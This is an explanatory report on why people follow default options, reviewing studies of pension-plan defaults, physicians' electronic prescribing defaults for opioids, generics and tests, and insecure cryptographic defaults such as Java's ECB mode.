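| Has worked in finance | +1.9 points | ±2.7 |
| Answered both questions about the pension system correctly | −4.5 points | ±2.5 |
| Rates own investment skill above other people's, rather than below | −5.7 points | ±3.3 |
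| Has a PhD, rather than less than an associate's degree | −8.3 points | ±5.7 |
| Has a net worth of $500,000 or more, rather than under $20,000 | −11.1 points | ±5.1 |
| Each extra point on a five-point procrastination scale | +3.9 points | ±2.4 |

Financial literacy made no detectable difference to whether people met the deadline, and the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a large one. Nor did having a finance degree or job, although people with these come closest to being experts. But these estimates adjust for everything else in the analysis, which could hide part of the benefit of literacy. For example, if learning about finance makes people more confident investors, and confident investors are more likely to choose a plan, adjusting for confidence would remove that benefit from the estimate. A two-question test is also a crude measure of literacy, which tends to make any real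 effect look smaller.

Knowledge of this particular pension system did predict an active choice. The questions testing it were basic, covering how much of their salary employees contribute and whether they pay Social Security tax. Brown and colleagues warn that people may have learned the answers while choosing a plan, or afterwards. If so, the knowledge resulted from making a choice and did not cause it.

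Procrastination had a clearer link to defaulting. Someone who scored 3 on the procrastination scale was about 8 percentage points more likely to default than an otherwise similar person who scored 1. Someone who keeps putting off the choice of a plan ends up with the default without ever having preferred it. People who said they weighed alternatives carefully defaulted as often as those who didn't. People who said they were always in a hurry didn't default more often either, which is some evidence against the idea that experts keep defaults because their time is scarce.

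The need to act unprompted may explain why literacy mattered so much in Agnew and Szykman's experiments but not in Illinois. Their participants had the form in front of them and could not put it off. The Illinois employees had six months to act and could forget, and financial knowledge does not help people remember a deadline. Unlike Brown and colleagues, Agnew and Szykman also compared high and low scorers without adjusting for wealth or education. Brown and colleagues do not report the unadjusted difference between literate and less literate employees, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast this difference in method explains.

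### Educated savers who do nothing

Defaults also affect people when they don't adjust for payments made on their behalf. Suppose an employer starts paying an extra 1,000 kroner a year into a worker's pension. If the worker was already saving as much as they wanted, they could save 1,000 kroner less elsewhere and be no worse off. If they do nothing, their total saving goes up by 1,000 kroner.

In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012) looked for these adjustments in 41 million observations on the Danish population's savings. When people moved to firms with larger automatic contributions, their saving rose significantly. According to the study's summary, most people pay no attention to what their employer contributes and so do not offset it.

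A tax change gave the researchers a second way to identify who was paying attention. When Denmark reduced the tax subsidy on pension saving for people in the top tax bracket, those who responded mostly moved money from pension accounts to other savings. Chetty and colleagues estimate that about 15% of people are active savers who respond to subsidies in this way, while 85% are passive. The active savers tended to be wealthier and more financially sophisticated. They were also more likely to offset changes in automatic contributions, so the same people seem to have been paying attention to both subsidies and automatic contributions.

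This supports the idea that sophisticated people are less subject to defaults, but it is better evidence about wealth than about knowledge, because savings records do not measure what people know. Wealthier people also have more money in other accounts, so they can more easily offset an automatic contribution by saving less elsewhere. A worker with no other savings could not do this, even with a perfect understanding of the situation.

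Denmark also has so few active savers that, if a third of Danes were financially literate, at least half of those literate people would have to be passive. Sophistication can therefore make people much more likely to respond even if most sophisticated people remain passive.

Academics are another useful test because they are highly educated and many manage their own pension investments. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported that longer-serving Harvard employees tended to stay in older health insurance plans, while new employees more often chose newer ones. They also found that most members of TIAA-CREF, the main pension provider for US academics, had never changed how they divided their contributions between investments. John Ameriks and Stephen Zeldes later followed TIAA-CREF members for about nine years and found that most made few or no changes to their portfolios.

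Neither study compared academics with less educated savers, so they cannot show whether education reduces inertia. They do show a great deal of inertia among highly educated people. But a professor of medieval history may know little about investing, and even an expert could have good reasons to leave a portfolio alone, since frequent trading costs money and the standard advice to long-term savers is to trade little.

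The default in these cases also differed from the one at Madrian and Shea's company. Many of the Harvard employees and TIAA-CREF members had chosen their plan or investments themselves, and doing nothing preserved that choice. Knowledge could help someone choose well on joining without making them more likely to revisit the choice twenty years later.

In *Investment defaults and retirement savings allocations*, a study funded by the TIAA Institute, McDonald, Richardson and Rietz (2021) conclude that employees with more financial knowledge or experience are less likely to use the default fund and more likely to build their own portfolio. An employee who builds a portfolio and then leaves it unchanged for two decades would look active in this study but passive in the work by Ameriks and Zeldes.

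### Leaving a default and choosing well

So far, leaving the default has served as a sign of good judgement. That makes sense when the default is a money market fund, which grows too slowly for most people decades away from retirement, but much less sense when the default is good.

Since 2000, Swedish workers have been able to choose among hundreds of funds for the 2.5% of their wages that goes into the premium pension. People who do not choose get a diversified, low-cost fund of shares. Anderson and Robinson (2019), in *Who Feels the Nudge?*, report that this default fund charged 0.12% of savings a year, while the median alternative charged 0.51%. If both funds earned 5% a year before fees, money in the more expensive one would be worth about 11% less after thirty years.

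Someone who wanted less risk could still reasonably leave that fund. But a saver who understood fees had a good reason to stay, so a simple count of leavers would misclassify some of the best-informed people as passive.

Anderson and Robinson surveyed a random sample of working-age Swedes and matched 2,502 of them to official records of their pension choices. Five questions tested financial literacy. While 92% of people understood compound interest, only 23% knew that bond prices rise when interest rates fall. The survey also asked people how many of the five they thought they had answered correctly, and whether past returns matter more than fees when choosing a fund.

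Financial literacy scores did not predict who left the default. Each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.5 percentage point lower chance of leaving, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. This estimate adjusts for people's views on fees and returns, which literacy may influence. More literate people were much less likely to answer "don't know" when asked for those views, and people who answered "don't know" were less likely to leave. Including this indirect effect gives a total of roughly one point per correct answer, which is still small.

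People's beliefs about funds were more informative. In the group that had to choose when the system began, those who strongly believed that past returns matter more than fees were 7 points more likely to leave the default than people with milder views. Those who strongly disagreed were 9 points less likely to leave. Literacy made people more likely to hold either strong view, so it gave some a reason to leave and others a reason to stay.

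A government campaign seems to have had a much larger effect than literacy or beliefs. When the system launched, the state advertised heavily to encourage people to choose their own funds. Savers who were in the system then were 43 percentage points more likely to have left the default than those who joined later. They were also older and had been in the system longer, so the campaign's effect is hard to separate completely from those differences, even though Anderson and Robinson adjusted for age.

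Leaving the default also exposed savers to salespeople. Telemarketing firms charged savers a monthly fee to move their money between funds, often making the same trades for thousands of customers at once. Sweden banned this in 2011, and the remaining firms opened their own funds. Customers of the large telemarketers earned about 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points a year less than other savers, after adjusting for risk.

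### Confidence without knowledge

Anderson and Robinson argue that the savers most at risk are those who do not realise how little they know, because they leave the default, pay higher fees and get worse returns. By contrast, savers who answered "don't know" to the question about fees and returns were about 11 points less likely to leave the default than those with mild views, and paid slightly lower fees on average.

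Some steps in this account have better support than others. Confidence was associated with having a strong view about funds, but it was associated with valuing fees at least as strongly as with valuing past returns. People who gave more wrong answers on the literacy test were less likely to put fees first, but no more likely to put past returns first. The analysis of who left the default did not include people's estimates of their own scores, so it does not directly show that overconfident people left more often.

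The difference in returns is also uncertain. Under one method of adjusting for risk, savers who put past returns first earned about 0.6 percentage points a year less than those who put fees first, a statistically significant difference. Under another method, the difference was about 0.4 points and was not significant. The survey does not establish that overconfidence caused people to leave the default, although the argument is plausible and the telemarketing losses are clear.

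Still, confidence may matter more than knowledge in Illinois too. Employees who thought they were better investors than other people were 5.7 percentage points less likely to end up with the default than those who thought they were worse, while scoring well on the literacy test made no difference. If leaving a default takes confidence, some people who leave will be overconfident.

Agnew and Szykman's research suggests who those people might be. The correlation between participants' test scores and how much they thought they knew was 0.77 among professors, who also scored highest, but only 0.17 among maintenance workers and 0.10 among people with no more than a high school education. Some of the less educated participants may have underestimated rather than overestimated themselves, but as a group they had a much poorer sense of whether they should override a default.

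### Judging the result

Keeping a default can also be a mistake. Brown and colleagues asked members in Illinois which plan they would pick if they could choose again. About 60% of those who had defaulted either wanted a different plan or were unsure, 21 percentage points more than among those who had made a choice.

Some of that gap could reflect the quality of the Traditional Plan, so Brown and colleagues also compared defaulters with members who had deliberately chosen the same plan. The defaulters were still 16 percentage points more likely to want a different plan or to be unsure. Among defaulters, 17% strongly wanted to switch, compared with 8% of those who had chosen the plan. Procrastinators were especially likely to regret defaulting, while people who prefer to let others decide were less likely to. Financial literacy again made no detectable difference.

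Regret doesn't reliably show whether someone chose badly. People who picked a plan may defend it because they chose it. Most members had also lost confidence in the Illinois legislature, which had underfunded the pension system for years, and this may have added to their regret. Some of those who let the deadline pass may have been right to do so. Members who expected to stay in the system for the rest of their careers were 6 percentage points more likely to default, and the Traditional Plan treats long-serving employees well.

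An experiment can avoid this problem by including options that are clearly worse than others. Isler, Rojas and Dulleck (2022), in *Easy to shove, difficult to show*, gave participants money to divide between savings accounts with different risks and returns. Some accounts were certain to pay less than another available account, so putting money in them was an error regardless of how much risk a person was willing to take.

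Isler and colleagues compared defaults with short, individually targeted lessons in financial literacy. The defaults substantially increased savings and reduced errors, while the lessons had no effect. But people who were already financially literate made better choices, especially if they understood compound interest. Either the lessons taught too little to matter, or literate people choose better partly because of something else about them, such as a habit of thinking carefully. Careful thinking also predicted good choices in the experiment.

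Financially literate people can make better choices overall and still be just as influenced by the default. Mrkva and colleagues tested how much the default influenced people, not how well they chose. Whether or not literacy reduces that influence, a well-chosen default is likely to help someone who keeps putting off a pension decision more than a lesson on compound interest would.

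## Why do physicians follow the defaults in their ordering systems?

Most savers choose a pension fund only a few times in their lives. Physicians train for years and choose drugs and tests every working day, so they have both domain knowledge and task experience. If expertise protects people from defaults, physicians should be among the hardest to influence.

When hospitals change the defaults in their ordering software, physicians' orders usually change too. In some cases prescriptions change by a tablet or two, while in others physicians almost stop ordering the alternative to the default. The size of the effect seems to depend mostly on how much physicians care about the choice. There is little sign that it depends on seniority, though few researchers have checked.

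### What the software fills in

Clinicians in most US hospitals prescribe drugs and order tests through an electronic health record, which also stores patients' notes. When a clinician starts a prescription, the software may fill in some fields, such as the number of tablets. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes 44 opioid products at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. The software typically filled in 30 tablets or left the field blank, depending on the product, and the prescriber could always enter another number.

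An order set is a list of standard orders for one condition, including drugs, tests and instructions. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Duplicate Inflammatory Marker Use* describes a hospital department with 49 order sets. Fourteen listed at least one of two blood tests for inflammation, but the boxes started unticked, so clinicians had to tick a test to order it. Other order sets come with boxes already ticked. Even an unticked list can influence what clinicians order, because anything missing from it takes longer to find.

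A clinician who overlooks a single setting may also order far more tests than intended. At the academic hospital described in *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing*, one order could make a test repeat at any interval from several times a day to once a week.

Changing a default usually takes seconds. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, describe the software at two University of Pennsylvania emergency departments. When a clinician typed an opioid order, the software listed 10 tablets first and 20 second. The clinician could pick either, edit the number, or click through to a larger database.

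A clinician may see any one default infrequently. The 104 emergency clinicians in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns* (Montoy, Coralic and colleagues, 2020) wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions in 20 weeks, or about two a week each. But each prescription has several fields and each patient may need several orders, so a clinician sees many pre-filled fields in a shift.

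### Changing the number of tablets at random

Montoy and colleagues ran their study at two Californian hospitals between November 2016 and July 2017. Before the study, the default opioid prescription was 20 tablets at UCSF Medical Center and 12 at Highland Hospital in Oakland. Every four weeks, the researchers changed the default for each of three opioids to 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or to a blank that forced clinicians to enter a number. They randomized the order of these settings separately for each opioid. They didn't tell the clinicians about the changes or the study.

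Clinicians prescribed an average of 0.19 more tablets (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22) for each extra tablet in the default. The figure would have been 1 if they had always accepted the default and 0 if they had ignored it. According to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020), the estimate fell to 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) in a model that adjusted for other factors. Raising the default from 5 tablets to 15 would therefore add about 0.8 to 1.9 tablets to the average prescription, which was 14.8 tablets before the study.

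The lower estimate may be safer because only UCSF had used a default of 20 and only Highland had used 12. Differences between the two hospitals' patients and staff could therefore affect any comparison involving those defaults.

Prescriptions also did not rise steadily with the default. Clinicians prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets when the default was 5 than when it was either 10 or 15, so moving it from 10 to 15 seems to have made almost no difference. In one comparison, clinicians prescribed more tablets under the lower default.

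Bachhuber and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 490 prescribers at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments. They randomly assigned half the sites to a default of 10 tablets for every opioid product, while the others kept their existing settings. The prescribers had a median of about 11 years in practice. The analysis covered 21,331 patients, none of whom had received an opioid prescription in the previous six months.

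| Share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Sites with the old settings | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |

After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the new default raised this share by 7.6 percentage points (6.1 to 9.2) and cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. The adjusted effect happens to equal the change at the sites with the old settings, where prescriptions were shrinking anyway. Without those sites for comparison, the estimate would have been about twice as large. Many other studies of opioid defaults only compare prescriptions before and after a change in the default, so their estimates may be too high.

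The effect was 2 points larger after the first six months than during them, even though prescribers had had time to get used to the new number. Evidently, experience with a default doesn't always teach people to override it, at least when they have no particular reason to object.

### A default can pull prescriptions up as well as down

Clinicians in the Penn emergency departments had to type the number of tablets themselves until new software introduced a default of 10, which allows a comparison between active choice and a default. Delgado and colleagues compared 3,264 prescriptions for a common opioid written before and after the change. The share written for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%.

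| Tablets prescribed | Change in share of prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | −5.0 points |
| 10 | +22.8 points |
| 11 to 19 | −13.3 points |
| 20 | −6.7 points |
| More than 20 | +2.3 points |

The average number of tablets didn't change significantly. Clinicians who might have prescribed 15 tablets now prescribed 10, but so did some who might have prescribed 6. A hospital that wants smaller prescriptions could therefore make some larger by setting the default above what its most cautious clinicians already prescribe. Delgado and colleagues suggest starting from the lowest quantity in use.

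Each department replaced its whole record system when its default changed, so the default may not explain everything. But one department switched a few weeks before the other. In the first four weeks, the share of 10-tablet prescriptions was 27.8 points higher in the department with the new software (17.4 to 37.5), so a general trend in prescribing can't account for the change.

Clinicians who rejected the default of 10 tablets often accepted the larger database's default of 28. Under the old software, only 4% of prescriptions for more than 20 tablets were for exactly 28, but under the new software half were. These clinicians had noticed the default of 10 and looked for something else, so inattention to it can't explain why they settled on 28. They seem to have wanted a larger prescription without having an exact number in mind.

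In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018) found that prescription quantities varied more after an emergency department stopped prefilling the quantity as 20 tablets. The default may have discouraged clinicians from tailoring the number to the patient.

### Generic drugs, laboratory tests and palliative care

Physicians use judgement to decide what quantity of opioids to prescribe, but choosing between a brand-name drug and its generic equivalent is usually simpler. The generic has the same active ingredient and costs less, so most physicians have little reason to insist on the brand.

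*Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) tested making generic drugs the default at four University of Pennsylvania clinics. In January 2012, the software began showing only generic drugs to the internal medicine doctors, who could opt out to see brand names too. Family doctors kept the old display and served as the comparison group. Relative to them, the internal medicine doctors increased their generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points (2.2 to 8.7) across three types of drug. The increase was 10.5 points for beta-blockers, 4.0 for statins and a statistically uncertain 2.1 for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

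The health system later tried a stronger design for all its prescriptions. The software substituted a generic whenever one existed, unless the physician ticked a box marked "dispense as written". Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) studied this change in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options*. Penn Medicine reports that generic prescribing rose immediately from 75% to 98%, and its innovation centre says the higher rate lasted at least two and a half years.

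Habit probably explains part of the difference in effect between the two versions. Under the second version, a doctor who still ordered by brand name would prescribe the generic. Getting the brand took a deliberate extra step, and hardly anyone took it. The 23-point increase comes from a before-and-after comparison, but the change was so sudden and large that a background trend is an unlikely explanation.

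Physicians also order fewer tests when ordering them becomes less convenient. *The effect of a test ordering software intervention* reports a randomised trial in which some family physicians got software with certain tests removed from its basic menu. Their orders for those tests fell from 31.3 to 13.9 per 100 consultations, compared with a fall from 33.8 to 30.8 among physicians with the usual software. The new software also marked some tests with green or red dots to show what US guidelines recommended, so some of the drop may have come from this advice rather than the shorter menu.

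Cardiologists respond similarly even when the tests concern the heart. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* describes three cardiology wards in Salzburg that removed two cardiac blood tests from their ordering profiles, bundles of tests that a clinician can order with one click. Doctors could still order both tests separately without restriction, but monthly orders fell by 66% for one and 76% for the other.

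Few people know more about when to order cardiac tests than cardiologists. But the wards' clinicians had helped to plan the change, and the hospital gave talks and distributed guidelines on when to use the tests. The cardiologists may have agreed that they were ordering too many. If so, the old bundle had been leading them to order tests they did not think necessary, and removing it brought their orders closer to their own judgement.

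A default can also prompt a decision that doctors might otherwise not make. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 562 advanced cancer patients, whom an algorithm identified from their records. For one group, the software prepared an order for a consultation with a palliative care specialist, who treats symptoms and helps patients plan their care. Oncologists could opt out but had to give a reason. With the default, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care.

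This 36-point difference reflects both the default and the need to justify opting out. An oncologist who wanted to decline had to think of a reason and record it, which takes more effort than unticking a box and may be embarrassing. The trial does not show how many oncologists would have opted out without having to give a reason. It does suggest that many had no firm objection to a consultation, even though they rarely arranged one unprompted.

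### Time pressure

Physicians may keep defaults because they are busy, especially in an emergency department. If so, it is probably because the default lets them skip working out how many tablets a patient needs, which takes longer than typing the number. Typing "12" over "20" takes about a second, so a clinician who writes two opioid prescriptions a week would save almost no time by avoiding the typing alone.

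The trial by Bachhuber and colleagues offers a rough test of whether time pressure is the main reason physicians follow the default. If it is, emergency clinicians should follow the default more than primary care doctors, because they usually have less control over their workload. There was no significant difference between the two settings, but the trial had only four emergency departments, and primary care doctors are often rushed as well.

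A better test would compare the same clinician's prescriptions on quiet and busy shifts. Hospitals already record when each patient arrives and when each prescription is written, so researchers could check whether clinicians accept more defaults when the waiting room is full. None of the opioid studies described here reports this comparison. Experiments outside medicine, described in the first section, suggest that defaults have more influence when people have less time to decide, but researchers imposed the time limits in those experiments.

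### Institutional guidance

Physicians also have good reason to read a default as advice. They know that hospitals choose many of these settings deliberately, and a number that appears on every prescription looks like hospital policy. Montoy and colleagues' study weakens this explanation, because the default changed at random every month and could differ between two similar drugs on the same day. A clinician who noticed this would have had little reason to treat it as a recommendation. But each clinician wrote only about eight prescriptions every four weeks, so many may not have noticed and may still have taken the default as advice.

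*Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines a default that clearly came with advice. In March 2021, the UCSF emergency department cut its default opioid prescription from 20 tablets to 12, after telling staff in two emails and at two meetings. The average prescription fell from 14.0 tablets to 12.0.

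That is a fall of 0.25 tablets per tablet removed from the default, more than either estimate from Montoy and colleagues. The announcement may have strengthened the effect by teaching clinicians about the guidelines. But Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, and prescriptions may have been shrinking anyway, as they were at Montefiore. The result better supports the more modest claim that clinicians do not reject a default just because someone tells them about it.

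It is also hard to explain why 28 tablets was a popular choice at Penn by saying that physicians treat defaults as guidance. Clinicians who chose it had already passed over the emergency department's own default of 10. They may have read 28 as the wider health system's advice, since it is a week's supply at four tablets a day, but it is at least as likely that they left the number on the screen because they found it acceptable.

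### Indifference and agreement

Much of the evidence is consistent with physicians following defaults because they are indifferent between the options. Nobody can predict exactly how many painkillers a patient with a broken wrist will need, so a physician may consider 10 tablets and 14 equally reasonable. In the switching model from the first section, the physician then gains too little from changing the default to justify even a tiny effort. The default can therefore affect how many tablets the physician prescribes without changing their view of what is good for the patient.

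Indifference would explain why the generic default was so effective once the software applied it to every prescription. It would also explain why prescriptions for 11 to 19 tablets fell the most at Penn, since switching to 10 makes less difference to someone planning to prescribe those quantities than to someone planning to prescribe 30. Moving the default in Montoy and colleagues' study had a small average effect, perhaps because many clinicians already had a number in mind. But the studies didn't ask physicians how strongly they felt about the quantity, so their indifference is only inferred from what they prescribed.

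Some prescriptions match a default because the physician would have chosen the same thing anyway. At Penn, clinicians chose 10 tablets in 20.6% of prescriptions when they had to enter the number themselves. If nothing else changed, nearly half of the prescriptions that matched the new 10-tablet default would have been for 10 tablets without it. Physicians also prescribed generics three quarters of the time before the software began substituting them.

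Knowing the risks of opioids doesn't seem to be enough to stop defaults from influencing doctors. In *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (Fernandez, 2020), Maria Raven, the senior researcher on the Montoy study, said it was striking that the defaults mattered at a time when doctors knew these risks and were generally careful. But a doctor who knows that opioids are dangerous can still have no firm view on whether a particular patient needs 10 tablets or 12, because that depends on how much pain the patient will have, which medical training only partly helps doctors predict.

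### When clinicians override, and when the default does harm

Physicians often override defaults when patients differ in what they need. After the change at Montefiore, 46% of prescriptions were still for more than 10 tablets. At Penn, 57% were for some number other than the default. In the palliative care trial, more than half of the patients with a default order had no consultation, although some may have declined it themselves or died before it. By contrast, physicians insisted on a brand-name drug in only about 2% of cases.

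These overrides don't always protect patients from a bad default. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) studied a Memphis emergency department that had used a default of 20 opioid tablets to speed up prescribing. The hospital removed the default in March 2018, so clinicians had to enter a number. The median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 12, and the average from 18.2 to 15.4. That reduction amounts to about 3,200 fewer tablets over the next four months.

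Some of that fall may have other causes, because the state and the country were both trying to reduce opioid use and the hospital had no comparison group. Still, the abrupt shift away from 20 tablets suggests that trained clinicians had been prescribing more than they thought necessary, despite having good reason to be careful. Unused tablets can end up with someone other than the patient, and larger first prescriptions are associated with a higher risk of long-term use.

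High defaults may be common. Johnson and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of US emergency departments had defaults above 12 tablets, roughly a three-day supply. Kit Delgado said in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* (George, 2020) that a national survey had found defaults of 30 tablets in 10% of emergency departments.

A default can also be too low. Bachhuber and colleagues found that the 10-tablet default led to no overall increase in repeat prescriptions or emergency visits in the month after a patient's first prescription. But the results were worse for schedule II opioids, which US law controls more tightly than the others in the study. The default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points higher for these drugs than for other opioids, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Some patients may have run out of tablets while still in pain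 and had to return for more.

This was one of several exploratory analyses, so it could be a chance finding. It still deserves attention because most of the other opioid studies would have missed such a problem, and a smaller average prescription is an improvement only if the patients who need more tablets still get them. Montoy and colleagues did not track undertreated pain or return visits, and Johnson and colleagues could not tell whether patients' pain was under control.

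### Do senior physicians resist defaults more?

Only a few studies compare clinicians with different amounts of training. US hospitals employ attendings, who have completed their specialist training, and residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have a shorter education than physicians but can also prescribe. Lord and colleagues group these two professions as advanced practice providers.

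| Clinicians | Change in tablets per prescription | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Memphis: default of 20 removed** | | |
| Emergency attendings | −4.9 | −6.5 to −3.2 |
| Emergency residents | −5.1 | −7.0 to −3.2 |
| Emergency advanced practice providers | −6.3 | −8.0 to −4.5 |
| Surgical attendings | −5.3 | −7.4 to −3.3 |
| Surgical residents | −0.3 | −1.9 to +1.3 |
| Surgical advanced practice providers | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
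| **UCSF: default cut from 20 to 12** | | |
| Physicians | −1.2 | −2.1 to −0.5 |
| Nurse practitioners | −2.3 | −3.4 to −1.1 |
| Physician assistants | −2.8 | −3.8 to −1.9 |

In the Memphis emergency department, attendings and residents cut their prescriptions by nearly the same amount, although the difference between them has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 tablets. Among surgeons, attendings changed their prescribing a great deal, while residents hardly changed theirs. If less experienced doctors depended more on the default, removing it should have affected residents more than attendings.

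Lord and colleagues suggest that the surgical results may instead reflect habits the residents formed under the old default, so that they kept prescribing 20 tablets after it was removed. They think it less likely that 20 tablets suited the residents' patients, because the attendings treated similar people. On this view, the default influenced residents more than attendings, but removing it could not reveal this, because residents who had only ever seen 20 had no older habit to return to, unlike attendings who had trained elsewhere.

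We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Lord and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians in different roles may have treated different kinds of patients and injuries, and that the hospital did not communicate with every group in the same way. Either difference could explain why the surgical residents did not change.

At UCSF, physicians reduced their prescriptions by less than nurse practitioners or physician assistants did, and Johnson and colleagues report that the effect differed significantly between groups. These results look more like evidence that training protects people from the influence of defaults, but physicians were already prescribing almost exactly the new default, so their numbers had less far to fall. They averaged 12.2 tablets before the change, compared with 16.5 for nurse practitioners and 14.8 for physician assistants. The proportional reductions were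 10% for physicians, 14% for nurse practitioners and 19% for physician assistants.

The statistical evidence also looks weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 implies. Going by the confidence intervals in the table, physicians and physician assistants differ by about 1.6 tablets, with a margin of error of about 1.3. Physicians and nurse practitioners differ by about 1.1 tablets, with a margin of error of about 1.4, so that difference could be due to chance.

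The first generic drug study at Penn found that attendings responded to the default much like the whole group of internal medicine doctors, so trainees are not the only ones who follow defaults. The results for residents were too imprecise to show whether they responded more or less than attendings.

Specialisation may matter more than seniority. *Implementation and Clinical Adoption of Precision Oncology Workflows Across a Healthcare Network* describes an order set for genetic tests on gastrointestinal cancers. After its introduction, 99% of orders from doctors at outlying sites were for recommended tests, compared with 92% of orders from doctors based primarily at the main campus. If the main campus had more specialists, they may have had more reasons to depart from the list, and they may also have seen more unusual patients. The paper did not measure doctors' expertise or compare how much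 each group's ordering changed after the order set was introduced.

The other studies provide less evidence about experience. Delgado and colleagues did not break their results down by seniority, and the main estimate from Montoy and colleagues combines physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Bachhuber and colleagues recorded each prescriber's years since medical school but used this only to adjust their estimates, and did not report whether the default had less effect on those with more years in practice. Because they assigned the defaults at random and had 490 prescribers, their data could provide much better evidence on this question than the before-and-after studies.

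Even that analysis would compare experts with other experts. First-year residents have medical degrees, and no hospital lets untrained people write prescriptions, so clinical records don't include the novices needed for a full test of whether expertise weakens the effect of defaults. Researchers could get closer by giving medical students, residents and attendings the same patients and randomly chosen defaults in a simulated ordering system.

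## Do programmers notice insecure defaults in cryptographic libraries?

Physicians follow defaults even in medicine, the subject they trained in, while programmers often face defaults in a subject they never studied. Most programmers who encrypt data are skilled with software but know little about cryptography, so they often fail to notice when a cryptographic library has an insecure default. Programming experience seems to help little, but the choice of library matters a great deal.

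### One missing setting in Java

A library is code that other programs can use, and its application programming interface (API) is the set of commands for using it. A cryptographic API lets a programmer encrypt a file in a few lines of code without writing the encryption algorithm.

In Java, a programmer can request AES, the most common cipher, by writing `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so it needs a rule, called a mode, for handling longer messages. According to Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation*, if the programmer doesn't name a mode, Java's standard encryption providers use electronic codebook mode (ECB) for many ciphers. The line above is therefore equivalent to `Cipher.getInstance("AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding")`, where the last part specifies how to fill an incomplete 16-byte block.

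ECB cuts the message into 16-byte blocks and encrypts each one separately with the same key. If *P*ᵢ is a block of text, *K* is the key and *C*ᵢ is the output, then

*C*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *P*ᵢ)

Equal blocks of text therefore always produce equal blocks of output. Suppose a clinic encrypts four test results, each exactly 16 characters long. The outputs below are invented and shortened.

| Patient | Text | Output in ECB mode | Output in CBC mode |
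|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result: negative | 8f31… | 5ad0… |
| 2 | Result: negative | 8f31… | c47e… |
| 3 | Result: positive | 2b9c… | 10f6… |
| 4 | Result: negative | 8f31… | e923… |

An eavesdropper who sees the ECB output can't decrypt it, but can tell that patient 3's result differs from the other three. If the eavesdropper knows that most results are negative, or finds out patient 1's result some other way, they can work out all four.

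The last column shows a safer mode, cipher block chaining (CBC). It combines each block with the previous block of output before encrypting it, and combines the first block with a random value called an initialization vector. Equal blocks therefore produce different outputs. Encrypting the same message twice also produces different outputs, as long as the program picks a new random value each time.

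Cryptographers have a standard test for this kind of leak. An attacker picks two messages of the same length, receives one of them encrypted, and guesses which it is. If the encryption is secure, the attacker can do barely better than chance. Against ECB, the attacker picks one message made of two identical blocks and another made of two different blocks. The encrypted blocks match only if the first message was encrypted, so the attacker is right every time.

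ECB is a silent default, meaning that a programmer can use it for years without any sign that something is wrong. In the clinic's program, for example, the recipient can decrypt the message, the tests pass, and the output looks random to anyone who doesn't compare blocks.

A programmer could learn about the problem from the documentation. Oracle advises programmers to name the cipher, mode and padding in full, partly because defaults differ between providers. In its guide for Java 8, Oracle adds that ECB "absolutely should not be used for multiple blocks of data". But this advice appeared in a long guide to providers, which someone writing one line of code has little reason to open. OpenJDK's *Add note to Cipher javadoc about using full transformation* is a request to Java's developers to repeat the advice on the reference page for the `Cipher` command. IBM's *Creating a Cipher Object* describes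 the same default on IBM's provider, where a request for the older cipher DES gives DES in ECB mode.

### Insecure encryption in real programs

For *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) wrote software that checks Android apps for cryptographic mistakes and ran it on 11,748 Google Play apps that used cryptographic APIs. It found at least one mistake in 10,327 of them, or 88%.

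The software looked for six mistakes: using ECB, using CBC with a predictable initialization vector, writing a fixed key into the program, two ways of protecting passwords too weakly, and starting a random number generator from a fixed value.

The share of apps that Java's default mode made insecure must therefore be lower than 88%. Some of the other mistakes have nothing to do with defaults. For example, a programmer has to type in a fixed key, so it can't result from leaving something out. Automatic checks can also count harmless code as a mistake. ECB is harmless when a program encrypts a single random block, and programmers sometimes use it to build a safer mode.

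Python programs seem to have fewer problems. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2021) examined 895 popular Python projects, 155 of which used cryptography in code its software could check. The software found where each program called a cryptographic library, then worked backwards through the code to find the value of each setting. It reported a definite misuse if it found an insecure value, and a potential misuse if it lost track of the value. It reported at least one definite or potential misuse in 81 of the 155 projects (52%).

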